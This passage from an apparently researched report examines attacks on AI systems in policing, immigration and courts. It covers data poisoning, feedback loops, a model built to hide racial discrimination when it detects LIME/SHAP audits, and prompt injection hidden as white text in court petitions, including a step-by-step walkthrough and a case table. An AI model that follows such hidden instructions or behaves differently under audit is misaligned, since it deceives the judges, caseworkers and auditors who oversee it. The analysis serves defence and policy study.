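The false gang entries in Los Angeles came closer to feeding a court's risk score than the invented tickets did. Officers there filled in cards about people they stopped, and police could use the cards to add people to CalGang, a database that police across California shared. In 2019 a mother complained after receiving a letter saying that the police had listed her son as a gang member. Supervisors found that the officers' body-camera video did not support the card. In 2020 prosecutors charged six officers with falsifying such cards and accused one of them of falsifying 43. California's attorney general then barred police from using the Los Angeles department's entries, which made up about a quarter of the database.

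The officers were reportedly under pressure to show results, so they may not have cared how the gang label was used afterwards. From 2015, ICE's tool gave nine points for suspected gang membership, enough to rate a person a high danger and recommend detention without bond. There is no evidence here that a false card from Los Angeles led to such a score, though a single false card would have been sufficient.

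### When the output becomes the input

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Officers record the incidents they find on patrol, and those records go into the next forecast. Districts with more patrols therefore produce more records, which lead to more patrols.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled predictive policing in 2018 as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find an incident, they add another ball of the same colour. Even when the districts' crime rates differ only slightly, nearly all the patrols eventually go to the one with the higher rate.

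The feedback loop in this model can preserve the effect of an attack, although the model itself includes no attacker. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate and start with ten balls each, and someone adds five false records for the first. The first district's share of the balls rises from 50% to 60%. If the police patrolled both districts equally, a thousand genuine records would bring that share down to 50.2%. In the urn, the expected share stays at 60% indefinitely, because the false records keep drawing extra patrols to the first district, where they find real incidents.

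If the two districts' crime rates differ, a few false records change how fast patrols concentrate but not where. An officer who keeps inventing incidents could also change where they concentrate, by making the quieter district look like the busier one.

Ensign and colleagues proposed giving more weight to incidents from districts that the police seldom visit. This corrects the feedback loop in which police record more crime where they patrol more, and are then sent back to the same places. But it would also give extra weight to a false report from a seldom-visited district.

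The urn model describes systems that rely on what patrols discover. Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the best-known program of this kind, in 2020. In February 2025, a European Union ban took effect on using only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will offend, but it does not cover forecasts about places.

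ICE's Hurricane Score rates people on a monitoring programme from 1 to 5 for how likely they are to abscond. Unlike the Risk Classification Assessment, it is a machine learning model, trained on closed cases. One of its inputs is how closely ICE already monitors the person. Mackler (2026) points out in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that strict monitoring therefore raises the score, and the higher score can justify stricter monitoring. If an officer put someone on a strict regime out of spite or by mistake, that person's score would rise, and the next officer might read it as independent evidence of risk.

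The government says officers treat the score as one factor among many. The US Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists the score as deployed and says the person scored has no way to appeal. Mackler described it in August 2026 as "previously used", so its present status is unclear. The department kept both ICE tools when it closed several other AI programmes at the end of 2024, according to Tech Policy Press's *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*.

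### Experiments on COMPAS data

Researchers have also tried deliberate attacks, mostly on records that ProPublica collected about several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They train their own models on the records to predict who was arrested again within two years, so the attacks don't target COMPAS itself.

Two groups used poisoning to make such models less fair. In outline, the attacker chooses false records *P* to

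maximise *U*(*θ*), where *θ* is the model that results from training on *D* and *P* together

*D* is the genuine data and *U* measures how unequally the model treats two groups. Choosing *P* is difficult because every change to it produces a different model, so the attacker has to estimate how the change will affect training.

David Solans, Battista Biggio and Carlos Castillo showed in 2020 that records computed in this way widened the gap between groups. The attack also worked when they had no access to the real model and computed the records on a substitute. Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues tried two other methods in 2021. One increased the statistical link between a person's group and the model's decision, and the other placed false records close to chosen people to shift the boundary between high and low risk.

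Both are far from the conditions in a working court. The attacker would have to alter the training file, or create false arrests and wait for a developer to collect the records. Poisoning would have no effect on the PSA until somebody recalculated its points. A tool would be easier to influence if a county refitted it on its own small set of records. The Connecticut troopers show that false records do get into official data, but troopers trying to look busy don't select the records that would do the most damage.

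A supplier has a different opportunity to cheat because it controls the model, and it may want to pass an audit to keep a contract. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race but appeared harmless when audited with two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. These methods explain a decision by feeding the model many altered versions of a real case and measuring how the result changes. The altered versions are often unrealistic, such as a teenager with a very long criminal record, so software can be trained to recognise them. Slack's model judged real people by race but switched to an innocent feature whenever it detected a test. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

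A supplier could plausibly cheat in this way, since Volkswagen did something similar with diesel engines, whose software reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. No supplier of court software is known to have done it. An auditor could catch Slack's model by ignoring the explanations and comparing its past decisions about black and white defendants, because the model has to discriminate in real cases to have any effect. The trick would be pointless with the PSA, because a defence lawyer can add up the points by hand.

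## Can the material that courts and caseworkers give to machines be forged?

The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about a defendant, but other systems in criminal justice and immigration take whatever is in the file, such as a still from a shop camera, an interview transcript or a lawyer's petition. Someone who can alter that material can influence the result without falsifying a police record.

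### Editing the search photograph

In a retrospective face search, the software ranks a database of known faces by similarity to the investigator's picture, called the probe. Somebody usually comes top, even if the right person isn't in the database. Changing the probe changes the ranking.

New York detectives once searched with a camera picture of a suspected thief and got no possible matches. They thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with Harrelson's photograph instead and picked someone from the results. Police eventually arrested the person they picked, according to Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L’15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology*. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Clare Garvie, 2019) reports that the same police force used a picture of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for assault.

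Suppose the real thief is in a database of a million people and has a similarity score of 0.4 with Harrelson. If one stranger in 1,000 is at least that similar to Harrelson, about 1,000 people will rank above the thief. The detectives would choose from a list of Harrelson lookalikes that probably left the thief out.

Police also combined pictures of people who looked alike into a single probe image and used 3D software to fill in missing parts of a face. Vice pointed out that a photograph showing 60% of a face could then receive a 95% confidence rating. That rating measures similarity to an image that the software partly generated.

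Garvie's examples look like carelessness, but an officer who wanted to implicate a particular person could do the same things on purpose. Blending that person's face into the probe could put them near the top of the list, for the same reason that a face morph matches both people blended into it. No such case seems to be on record.

American rules on face searches are mostly local. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence was entitled to details of the search, including the original probe image and any edited copies, which lets a defence expert check what the editing changed. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match. Under a 2024 settlement with him, they may not arrest anyone on a face search alone, and they need other evidence before they put the person in a photo line-up. The line-up rule matters because the software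 picks people who look like the probe, so a witness could easily make the same mistake.

### Language models in asylum and police work

The UK Home Office has run small pilots of two language-model tools on asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other finds and summarises information about conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers both pilots. The interview tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN, an immigration law information service.

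Specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, even though nobody had tried to deceive the software. After those checks, 23% of users were still not fully confident in the summaries, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

In April 2026, the minister Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). EIN also reported a legal opinion, written for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, which objected that both tools write new text for the caseworker to consider instead of just indexing the sources. The objection seems fair, because a caseworker who relies on a summary may never notice what it leaves out.

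An applicant would find it hard to hide an instruction in an interview transcript, because they would have to say it aloud to an official. It would be much easier to hide one in a letter or certificate if the Home Office extended the tool to those documents.

Some American police forces use software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. In a randomised trial at a New Hampshire police department, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) found no time savings. A sergeant in Heber City, Utah, estimated that such software saved six to eight hours a week, but one draft there stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

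That draft was an accident, but it shows that anyone within range of the microphone can contribute to the report. Officers are supposed to correct the draft. They would notice the frog, but could more easily overlook a sentence that a suspect shouted for the camera to record. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose their use of AI in a report and keep the first draft, so a defence lawyer can find out what the officer changed.

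### How a hidden sentence gets into a summary

Suppose a student applies for a visa with a letter from a landlord. Someone has added an instruction to the letter, in white type on the white page, to mention that the student plays the trombone. A caseworker asks a language model to summarise the letter.

1. Software extracts the text from the letter. It includes the white line, because colour is only formatting.
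2. The software joins the agency's standing instructions, the caseworker's request and the letter into one long text.
3. The model writes the summary a word or part of a word at a time, and everything in the long text can affect each choice.
4. If the model follows the white line, the summary mentions the trombone. The caseworker can't see where this came from without selecting the text or checking the file another way.

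This is prompt injection. The trombone is harmless, but an instruction to leave out an earlier visa refusal would work the same way and be harder to catch, because nothing in the summary would look odd.

In symbols, the model chooses each new piece of text *yᵢ* using the probabilities

*p*(*yᵢ* | *s*, *u*, *d*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁)

where *s* is the standing instructions, *u* is the caseworker's request and *d* is the document. Markers separate the three parts, and developers train models to take orders from *s* and *u* but not from *d*. However, this is only a learned tendency, and the wording of *d* can sometimes overcome it. A well-written database program has a firmer barrier. It sends commands and data separately, so a name that someone types into a form can't run as a command.

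An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the attacker's skill and number of attempts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of strong attacks. A single attempt worked about 5% of the time, and an attacker with ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. Newer models may well do better. Published defences have often been weaker than they first appeared. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

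A lawyer usually files a petition once, but can first test it on a commercial model at home as often as they like, which a traveller facing a border gate cannot do. Testing is less useful if the court runs its own software with its own instructions, because a petition that worked at home may fail there.

### Hidden text in real cases

In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* (2025), the Louisiana judge Schlegel asked whether litigants might hide instructions for courts' AI tools, and called the question "a thought exercise". That same year, a lawyer in São Paulo filed a petition containing such an instruction. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) reports that the court found it in May 2026, and that judges in Pará and Minas Gerais fined lawyers over similar text that month.

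Brazil's Supreme Federal Court detected its first case of prompt injection in September (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*). Within a week, a justice had fined a lawyer in another case (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*). 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a Connecticut case from July, which the law firm Ifrah Law thinks is the first confirmed attempt against an American court.

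| Court | What the hidden text asked for | Who found it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo state court | Free legal aid, urgent relief and a summons for the defendant | The court, using AI tools | A demand for an explanation |
| Labour court, Pará | A superficial reply to the petition, with no challenge to its documents | The court's Galileu software | Fine of 84,200 reais for two lawyers |
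| Ibirité court, Minas Gerais | Summaries that favoured the claimant over a bank | The bank's lawyers | Fine of 8,100 reais |
| Supreme Federal Court, dispute over a public job | A favourable view of the appeal, with over 400 words of argument | The court's technology office | Two votes for a fine of 3,242 reais |
| Supreme Federal Court, criminal case | Refusal of all commands given to GPT | The court's technical staff | Fine of 5,000 reais |
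| Connecticut Superior Court | Output that agreed with the plaintiff | Someone at the court who noticed extra white space | Plaintiff must file on paper |

Most of these disputes were about money or jobs. The criminal case involved a man accused over the attack on Brazil's government buildings on 8 January 2023. The hidden text seems more likely to stop a tool from working than to win the case. The lawyer denied inserting it and said a colleague had supplied the finished document.

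The instruction in the Pará petition makes most sense as a way to weaken an opposing lawyer who drafts with AI, because replying to a petition is the other side's job. The court's own software, Galileu, may therefore not have been the target, but it blocked the text anyway. The two lawyers said they had wanted to protect their client from AI.

The lawyer in the public job dispute admitted the tactic and said he had been distressed that lower courts had not considered his argument. Justice Cristiano Zanin replied that he did not use AI to analyse cases. The Connecticut court doesn't use AI to review filings either, so there was no AI for the plaintiff's text to influence. The judge still punished the attempt because a party must not send a hidden message that the other side can't answer.

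The plaintiff called the hidden text an audit with only two possible outcomes. Either the court used no AI and nobody would find the text, or an AI tool would process the text and confirm that the court used AI. He left out the outcome that worried the judge, that a tool would follow the instruction without anyone noticing. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This single test used a clumsy instruction, so it is weak evidence of whether a better one would work.

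There is no evidence that hidden text changed the outcome of any of these cases. But we know about them because somebody found the text, and a successful attempt would be less likely to be noticed. Systematic searches should be more informative. According to the minutes in STJ (2026), Brazil's Superior Court of Justice was using its AI computers to analyse prompt injection by August 2026. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported that by November the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings.

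There appears to be no record of anyone hiding text in a document for a visa or asylum case to influence the software that reads it. That could be because few immigration tools read documents from outside the agency, or because agencies don't publish what they find. Job applicants do try this, though. The law firm Mintz (2026) cites a study of nearly 200,000 résumés in which about 1% contained such text. In July 2025, journalists also found academic manuscripts with hidden requests for favourable reviews.

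### Filters, warnings and human readers

*Nota Técnica* (2026), from the CNJ, the council that oversees Brazil's courts, advises courts to treat everything in a case file as untrusted data. It recommends that software separate the visible text from anything suspicious before a model processes the file, filter the model's output and keep logs.

One way to remove white text is to turn each page into an image and give the model only the words that software can read in the image. This should work well against text that exactly matches the page, but it may not catch very pale grey text, which a scanner might pick up and a person might miss. The Connecticut plaintiff made this point about the order to file on paper.

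Filters that look for commands have a different weakness, because hidden text can influence a machine without containing any. Much of the hidden text in the Brazilian job dispute was legal argument that would normally belong in a petition, and it was suspicious only because it was hidden.

CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance for judges in Minas Gerais, recommends giving AI tools narrow tasks, such as extracting information, and never asking them to weigh evidence. This limits what an attacker can gain, because a tool that only copies dates into a form can't recommend urgent relief, though it can still get a date wrong.

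The guidance also offers a prewritten warning that judges can add to their requests, telling the model to ignore instructions from the parties and report any it finds. The warning should help against crude attempts, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the parties' instructions, so a well-designed injection could still override it.

The warning's next instruction is for the model to draft a ruling that fines whoever inserted the text the maximum amount and refers the matter to prosecutors. This seems unwise, because someone could hide a clumsy instruction in a document that a rival was going to file, and the model would draft a ruling punishing the rival. Elsewhere, the same guidance suggests that the judge first ask the party whether the petition contains hidden text, which gives an innocent filer a chance to explain.

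CIJMG expects critical reading by the judge's staff to neutralise any injection that gets past the filters. That is too optimistic if they read only the model's draft, because the draft won't show them that an argument is missing. CNJ is more cautious and stresses that human supervision works only if people can see the sources and the suspicious content. Checking every summary against the whole file would catch more omissions, but it would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

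### Fake recordings, and real ones that people call fake

Deepfakes can defeat remote identity checks, and people can also offer them to a court as evidence. In September 2025 a California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, threw out a civil lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. A November 2025 memorandum to the federal evidence rules committee, cited in a witness statement in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), found no reported case discussing a deepfake exhibit. That finding is compatible with the California ruling because many trial court orders never appear in the published reports.

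The opposite tactic is to claim that a genuine recording is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit that liars gain from this the "liar's dividend". Making the claim requires no technical skill, and the claim becomes more plausible as deepfakes improve. Two defendants charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 suggested that AI might have created or altered video of them, and both were convicted. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge was not persuaded and ordered Musk to testify about whether he had made the statements.

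Deepfake detectors can't settle such disputes alone. As with morphs at a border, if fakes are rare, most recordings a detector flags may be genuine. A judge would need other evidence, such as the original file, the device that recorded it or a witness who was there.

Under the current US federal rules, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A witness's testimony that the video accurately shows what happened can meet that standard. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) describes a draft Rule 901(c) under which the opponent would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is a deepfake. The party offering it would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

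The first step, which requires a challenger to produce some evidence of forgery, is a sensible answer to the liar's dividend. If a bare accusation were enough, anyone facing an inconvenient video could force the other side to pay for an expert. But in criminal trials the prosecution offers much of the video, so the defendant would often have to find that evidence. A defendant who can't afford an expert or can't get the original file might be unable to support a good objection.

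By May 2026 the committee had drafted the rule but not approved it. A separate proposal, Rule 707, would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. According to Mondaq, Rule 707 drew more than 70 written comments, and the committee did not advance it in May. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Any rule it approves would still have to pass through the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, so judges will rely on the existing rules for some time.

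## How often have such attacks happened?

Smugglers have sold morphed passports, and lawyers have hidden instructions in court petitions. But testing Herpig's prediction that high stakes make a system a prime target would take attack rates for both high-stakes and low-stakes systems, not just a list of cases. An attack rate is the number of attacks divided by the number of opportunities. No such rate seems to exist for border gates, street cameras or risk scores.

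Even a simple count of attacks is hard to get, because only some of them reach the public record. The number on record is roughly

*N* × *d* × *k* × *r*

where *N* is the number of attacks, *d* is the share that anyone notices, *k* is the share of those that people recognise as attacks and not errors, and *r* is the share of recognised attacks that become public.

Suppose people attack a country's border gates 1,000 times in a year and its benefits office 200 times. If border officials notice 10% of the attacks, recognise 50% of those as attacks and publish 10% of the ones they recognise, the public record will include five. If the benefits office notices 50%, recognises 80% of those and publishes 50% of the ones it recognises, the record will include 40. The benefits office will look like the more common target, although people attacked it a fifth as often.

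### What the databases count

The best-known public list is the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. Reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME, and TechRound (2026) gives a total of 346 incidents for 2025. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warned readers not to treat clusters of entries as a measure of frequency. Kosovo has a large cluster because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there, then worked backwards through the local news. A similar search of news about border control might also produce a cluster.

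Most of the malicious incidents in the database aren't attacks on AI systems. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the entries, attributes 35% of all incidents and 57% of those in 2025 to malicious actors. But 329 of the 426 malicious incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, in which people typically use AI to deceive other people. MIT says a language model does the sorting. The OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), an entry in a separate incident monitor, is about scammers who posed as tax officials, and its label is also machine-written.

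The hidden text in the Pará labour-court petition, which Atherton lists, is a clear attack on a justice system's software. Two other entries concern people in Maryland and Florida whom police allegedly arrested wrongly after a face recognition search, but nobody appears to have deceived the software in either case.

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that the American research organisation MITRE keeps up to date, is more relevant to the prediction because it covers attacks on AI systems specifically. The July 2026 version has 68 case studies. MITRE classes 50 of them as exercises, mostly tests and demonstrations by researchers, and 18 as incidents. None of the 18 happened at a border gate, in a street camera network or in a court. In the closest case, security researchers got into an exposed code repository at Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police.

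Two of the incidents, one in California and one in China, did involve government identity checks. From October 2020 to December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California under stolen identities. He photographed himself in wigs, put the pictures on forged driving licences and wore the same wig for the selfie that the identity service ID.me required. The face matcher correctly matched the two pictures of him, but the document check failed to detect the forged licences. He collected at least $3.4 million, and a court later sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

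In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Their answers reflect how prepared they were rather than how often they were attacked. Kathrin Grosse presented a larger survey at a research seminar in July 2022. Some industry attendees responded that "real attackers guess", and practitioners apparently did not see most of the attacks in the research literature as a problem. They may have been right, but surveys can't count attacks that companies failed to notice.

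Official threat reports give better counts of intrusions than of attempts to fool cameras with a disguise. A failed login leaves an entry in a log, but a disguised person walking past a camera does not. Log entries are probably why security agencies could describe more than 10,000 cameras that Russian military intelligence had targeted.

### The Shanghai tax fraud

Chinese tax authorities use official invoices to track payments between businesses, so a company with a fake invoice can claim costs it never had. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district said a criminal group registered a shell company and issued fake invoices to clients through it. To do this, the group had to pass a face check on a government-run platform.

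The group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. An app turned the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. During the check, a special phone sent the video to the platform while its camera stayed off, and the platform accepted the video as proof that the right person was present.

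This was an injection attack. The phone cost 1,650 yuan (about $250), according to ID Tech, and the invoices totaled 500 million yuan (about $76 million). According to a notice from January 2021, prosecutors had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018, about three years before the public heard of the fraud.

Later summaries made the crime look bigger. MITRE writes that the pair fraudulently collected $77 million, but that is roughly the total value written on the fake invoices, and the sellers presumably kept only a small part of it. At a hypothetical commission of 2%, the group would have earned 10 million yuan, which is consistent with the "millions of yuan" reported by The Star (2021). AVID (2023), another database, repeats MITRE's figure and lists the case as an "adversarial example", although the attackers did not compute a pattern to confuse the model.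 Anyone who combined the two databases could count the crime twice, once under the wrong method.

The basic facts seem solid, since prosecutors and a suspect quoted in a Chinese newspaper gave compatible accounts and the method has been used again since. Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* describes a student in Changsha who turned victims' photographs into AI-generated videos and used them to reset payment passwords. He was sentenced to one year and ten months in prison. In April 2026, fraudsters in Ahmedabad reportedly used deepfakes to change the phone number linked to a businessman's record in Aadhaar, India's national identity system.

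The Shanghai case is good evidence that people will attack a government face check when they can make money by defeating it. It is also relevant to travel-permit apps, which people use on their own phones, but much less relevant to staffed gates.

### Do attackers need to compute anything?

In most of the camera experiments, researchers designed the patterns on glasses and clothing by calculating a gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would affect a model's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database to see whether criminals ever do the same, and found no incident that stemmed from such a calculation.

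They then obtained data from a security company whose software looks for phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to review by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that had been around for decades. MITRE describes some of these as manual changes to company logos. The altered logos got past the model that looked for brand impersonation, but other parts of the system still flagged the pages.

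Real attackers usually face a whole system rather than a single model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers will choose the method that achieves their aim with the least money and effort, and that researchers measure both badly. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

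A 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector shows why effort matters. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove their claim. The phishing data could also miss successful computed attacks, because the sample consisted of pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Such an attack could make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would then never reach the experts. The study therefore provides strong evidence that simple tricks are common, but it does little to rule out sophisticated ones.

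More recent work mostly supports the argument without closing that gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it relies on Apruzzese's earlier work for this, so it isn't an independent check. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes the useful objection that an attacker without gradients can still make random changes, keep the one that works best and repeat. This is a less efficient way to search for the model's weak points, and it requires some response from the system after each try, which a suspect walking past a police camera doesn't get.

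Computed attacks are also getting easier. Kalidasu and Ganapathy had AI coding assistants write all the software for their number-plate border, so attackers' lack of skill protects a camera less than it did in 2022. Language models have also made it possible to attack a model without any computation, as when a lawyer hides an instruction in a petition. In June 2025 researchers found an unfinished piece of malware that contained a similar instruction, telling any AI tool that examined it to report no malware. It didn't work on the models they tried. The claim that attackers prefer simple means has held up well, but those means now include attacks on the model itself.

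### Why attacks go unrecorded

Investigators could trace the tax and unemployment frauds through false invoices and payments, but a traveller who fools a border gate leaves a record that looks like an ordinary crossing. Known cases therefore probably over-represent attacks aimed at getting money and attacks by people who made mistakes.

Even when someone discovers a wrong result, it may not look like an attack, as Herpig warned. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe the same difficulty in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drawing on their tests of deployed systems with millions of users. A false non-match at a street camera could come from a disguise, a shadow or a bad watchlist photograph, and police have little reason to investigate when the system reports no match.

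Agencies also have reasons to keep quiet, since publishing a weakness is embarrassing and may help the next attacker. The public summary of the audit of Europe's border database left out the flaws. In China, whoever took data from the Shanghai police released samples, and journalists confirmed details in them, according to MERICS's *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection*. Without that release, the public might never have learned of the theft. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes its record as always "a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

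Claims about motives are also hard to test because MITRE lists the attacker as unknown in nine of its 18 incidents. Without knowing who attacked a system, it is hard to tell whether the high stakes attracted them or they would have broken into any poorly secured system.

### Who benefits from alarming demonstrations

Companies that sell defences have an incentive to publicise attacks. Staff at iProov, which sells identity checks, showed that a live deepfake could defeat mobile identity checks of the kind banks use, and the demonstration became one of MITRE's case studies. In the announcement, reported by Fintech News Singapore, the company's chief scientist spoke of "an explosion in attack vectors". By December 2025 iProov was citing the case study while urging organisations to choose suppliers tested against a particular European standard, according to InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets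 AI threats to KYC systems* (2025). The weakness is probably real, since the US government's own tests also found that many liveness checks perform badly. But MITRE classes the case as an exercise, and a company's test of its own attack doesn't show how many criminals use it.

Researchers also gain more from reporting a successful attack than a failed one. Published studies of attacks on image classifiers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found the attacks less effective on commercial cloud services and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments. Most published traffic-sign attacks fail on real cars, which also suggests that published results overstate how well attacks work in practice.

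*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises a different doubt about supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE's list. In some, researchers attacked a live system without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to attack it. That objection has less force for the systems here, because a smuggler has a reason to fool a border gate. Suppliers of the attacked systems may also play down a weakness, as Flock arguably did with its exposed cameras.

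### The known cases compared

The table lists the main cases, across the three fields, of people deceiving, misusing or breaking into a system, or trying to. It leaves out laboratory experiments, honest errors and lawful policy changes.

| Field | Case | Attacker | Method | Was the model itself a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | Morphed Slovenian passports | Document sellers and their clients | Face morph | Yes, the gate's face matcher |
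| Border | Morphed German passport | Activists | Face morph | No, only the passport office |
| Border | Pictures taken from Perceptics | Supplier's staff, then a hacker | Unauthorised copying, then intrusion | No |
| Surveillance | Verkada cameras | Activist hackers | Exposed support account | No, they used it to search |
| Surveillance | Mexico City cameras | Hacker for a drug cartel | Intrusion | No |
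| Surveillance | Tehran traffic cameras | Israel, according to officials | Intrusion | No |
| Surveillance | Cameras on routes to Ukraine | Russian military intelligence | Default and guessed passwords | No |
| Surveillance | Number plate searches in Palos Heights | Federal officer | Borrowed login | No |
| Justice | False gang cards in Los Angeles | Police officers, according to prosecutors | False records | No |
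| Justice | Invented traffic tickets in Connecticut | State troopers | False records | No |
| Justice | Hidden text in Brazilian petitions | Lawyers | Prompt injection | Yes, though some courts used no such tool |
| Justice | Deepfake witness in California | Parties to a lawsuit | Forged evidence | No, the target was the judge |

The model was a target in two of the twelve cases in the table. Nobody in any of the twelve wore an adversarial pattern, and nobody is known to have tried to poison a training set, although the false police records could have poisoned one by accident.

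The figure of two in twelve is not an attack rate, and the answer also depends on what is counted. The Slovenian case covers more than 40 people, a Brazilian court found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, and the Russian campaign targeted over 10,000 cameras. Almost everything in the table is password guessing if we count events, while the most common method by case is still getting into a system or its records. That pattern seems robust because it appears in all three fields.

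### Spam filters and social networks

Systems that make trivial decisions are also attacked, which suggests that high stakes are not the main cause of attacks. A single spam message matters very little, yet by 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their emails to mislead filters that had learned from examples. Content moderation is under similar pressure. Facebook reportedly removes around seven billion fake accounts a year.

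The expected-gain calculation explains this, since a small gain is enough when an attempt costs almost nothing and rarely leads to punishment. Suppose a message that gets through is worth one cent to a spammer, 5% get through, and each costs a hundredth of a cent to send. The spammer then makes an average profit of 0.04 cents per message. The traveller with the false identity expected a profit of 2,500 euros from one attempt at a gate, and the spammer would have to send 6.25 million messages to expect the same. A filter would therefore receive millions of attacks for each one at the border.

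Attacks can therefore be frequent even when the stakes are low, and high stakes may not be the best predictor of frequent attacks. How easily an attacker can try again probably matters more. The stakes seem to affect how much effort an attacker will put into a single target. A spammer gives up on a difficult mailbox and tries another, whereas Israel reportedly kept access to Tehran's cameras for years because it was targeting particular people.

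A spam filter's small decisions add up to a great deal of money, so someone defending Herpig could reply that it has high stakes. But counting stakes this way makes the prediction nearly impossible to refute, because almost any system that people bother to attack will be worth something to them in total.

A fairer test would compare decisions that differ in their stakes but are equally easy to attack. For example, a court could search all its petitions for hidden text and see whether lawyers hide it more often in large claims than in small ones. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has started looking for hidden text, so it may be able to make that comparison.

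## Who should be allowed to know how these systems work, test them and evade them?

Agencies often keep the details of their scoring and recognition systems secret, saying that publication would help people cheat. But secrecy also denies the same details to defendants who want to contest a score and researchers looking for faults.

### What publication gives a cheat

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming as a deliberate change in behaviour that alters an algorithm's estimate without altering what is being estimated. Someone who straps their fitness tracker to a dog to please a health insurer is gaming the insurer's algorithm, but someone who takes up running for the same reason is not, because their fitness changes too.

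Their policing example comes from Operation Pipeline, an American project that taught officers to spot drug couriers on major highways. The signs included a single key on the key ring (which suggests a borrowed or rented car), fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can give its drivers extra keys and tell them to throw away the bags. It could also pay a petrol station to hand out free air fresheners, so that innocent drivers look suspicious too. Officers who relied on the list would then search more innocent people and catch fewer couriers.

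This is a good argument for secrecy, because the gaming harms other people. But Bambauer and Zarsky point out that a large drug ring learns from its own drivers where the police stop cars, while innocent drivers know much less. A secret list may therefore be secret mainly from innocent people. American police can't rely on secrecy in any case, since they have to explain most stops and searches. They can instead change the signs they look for, or watch places that couriers can't easily avoid, such as bridges.

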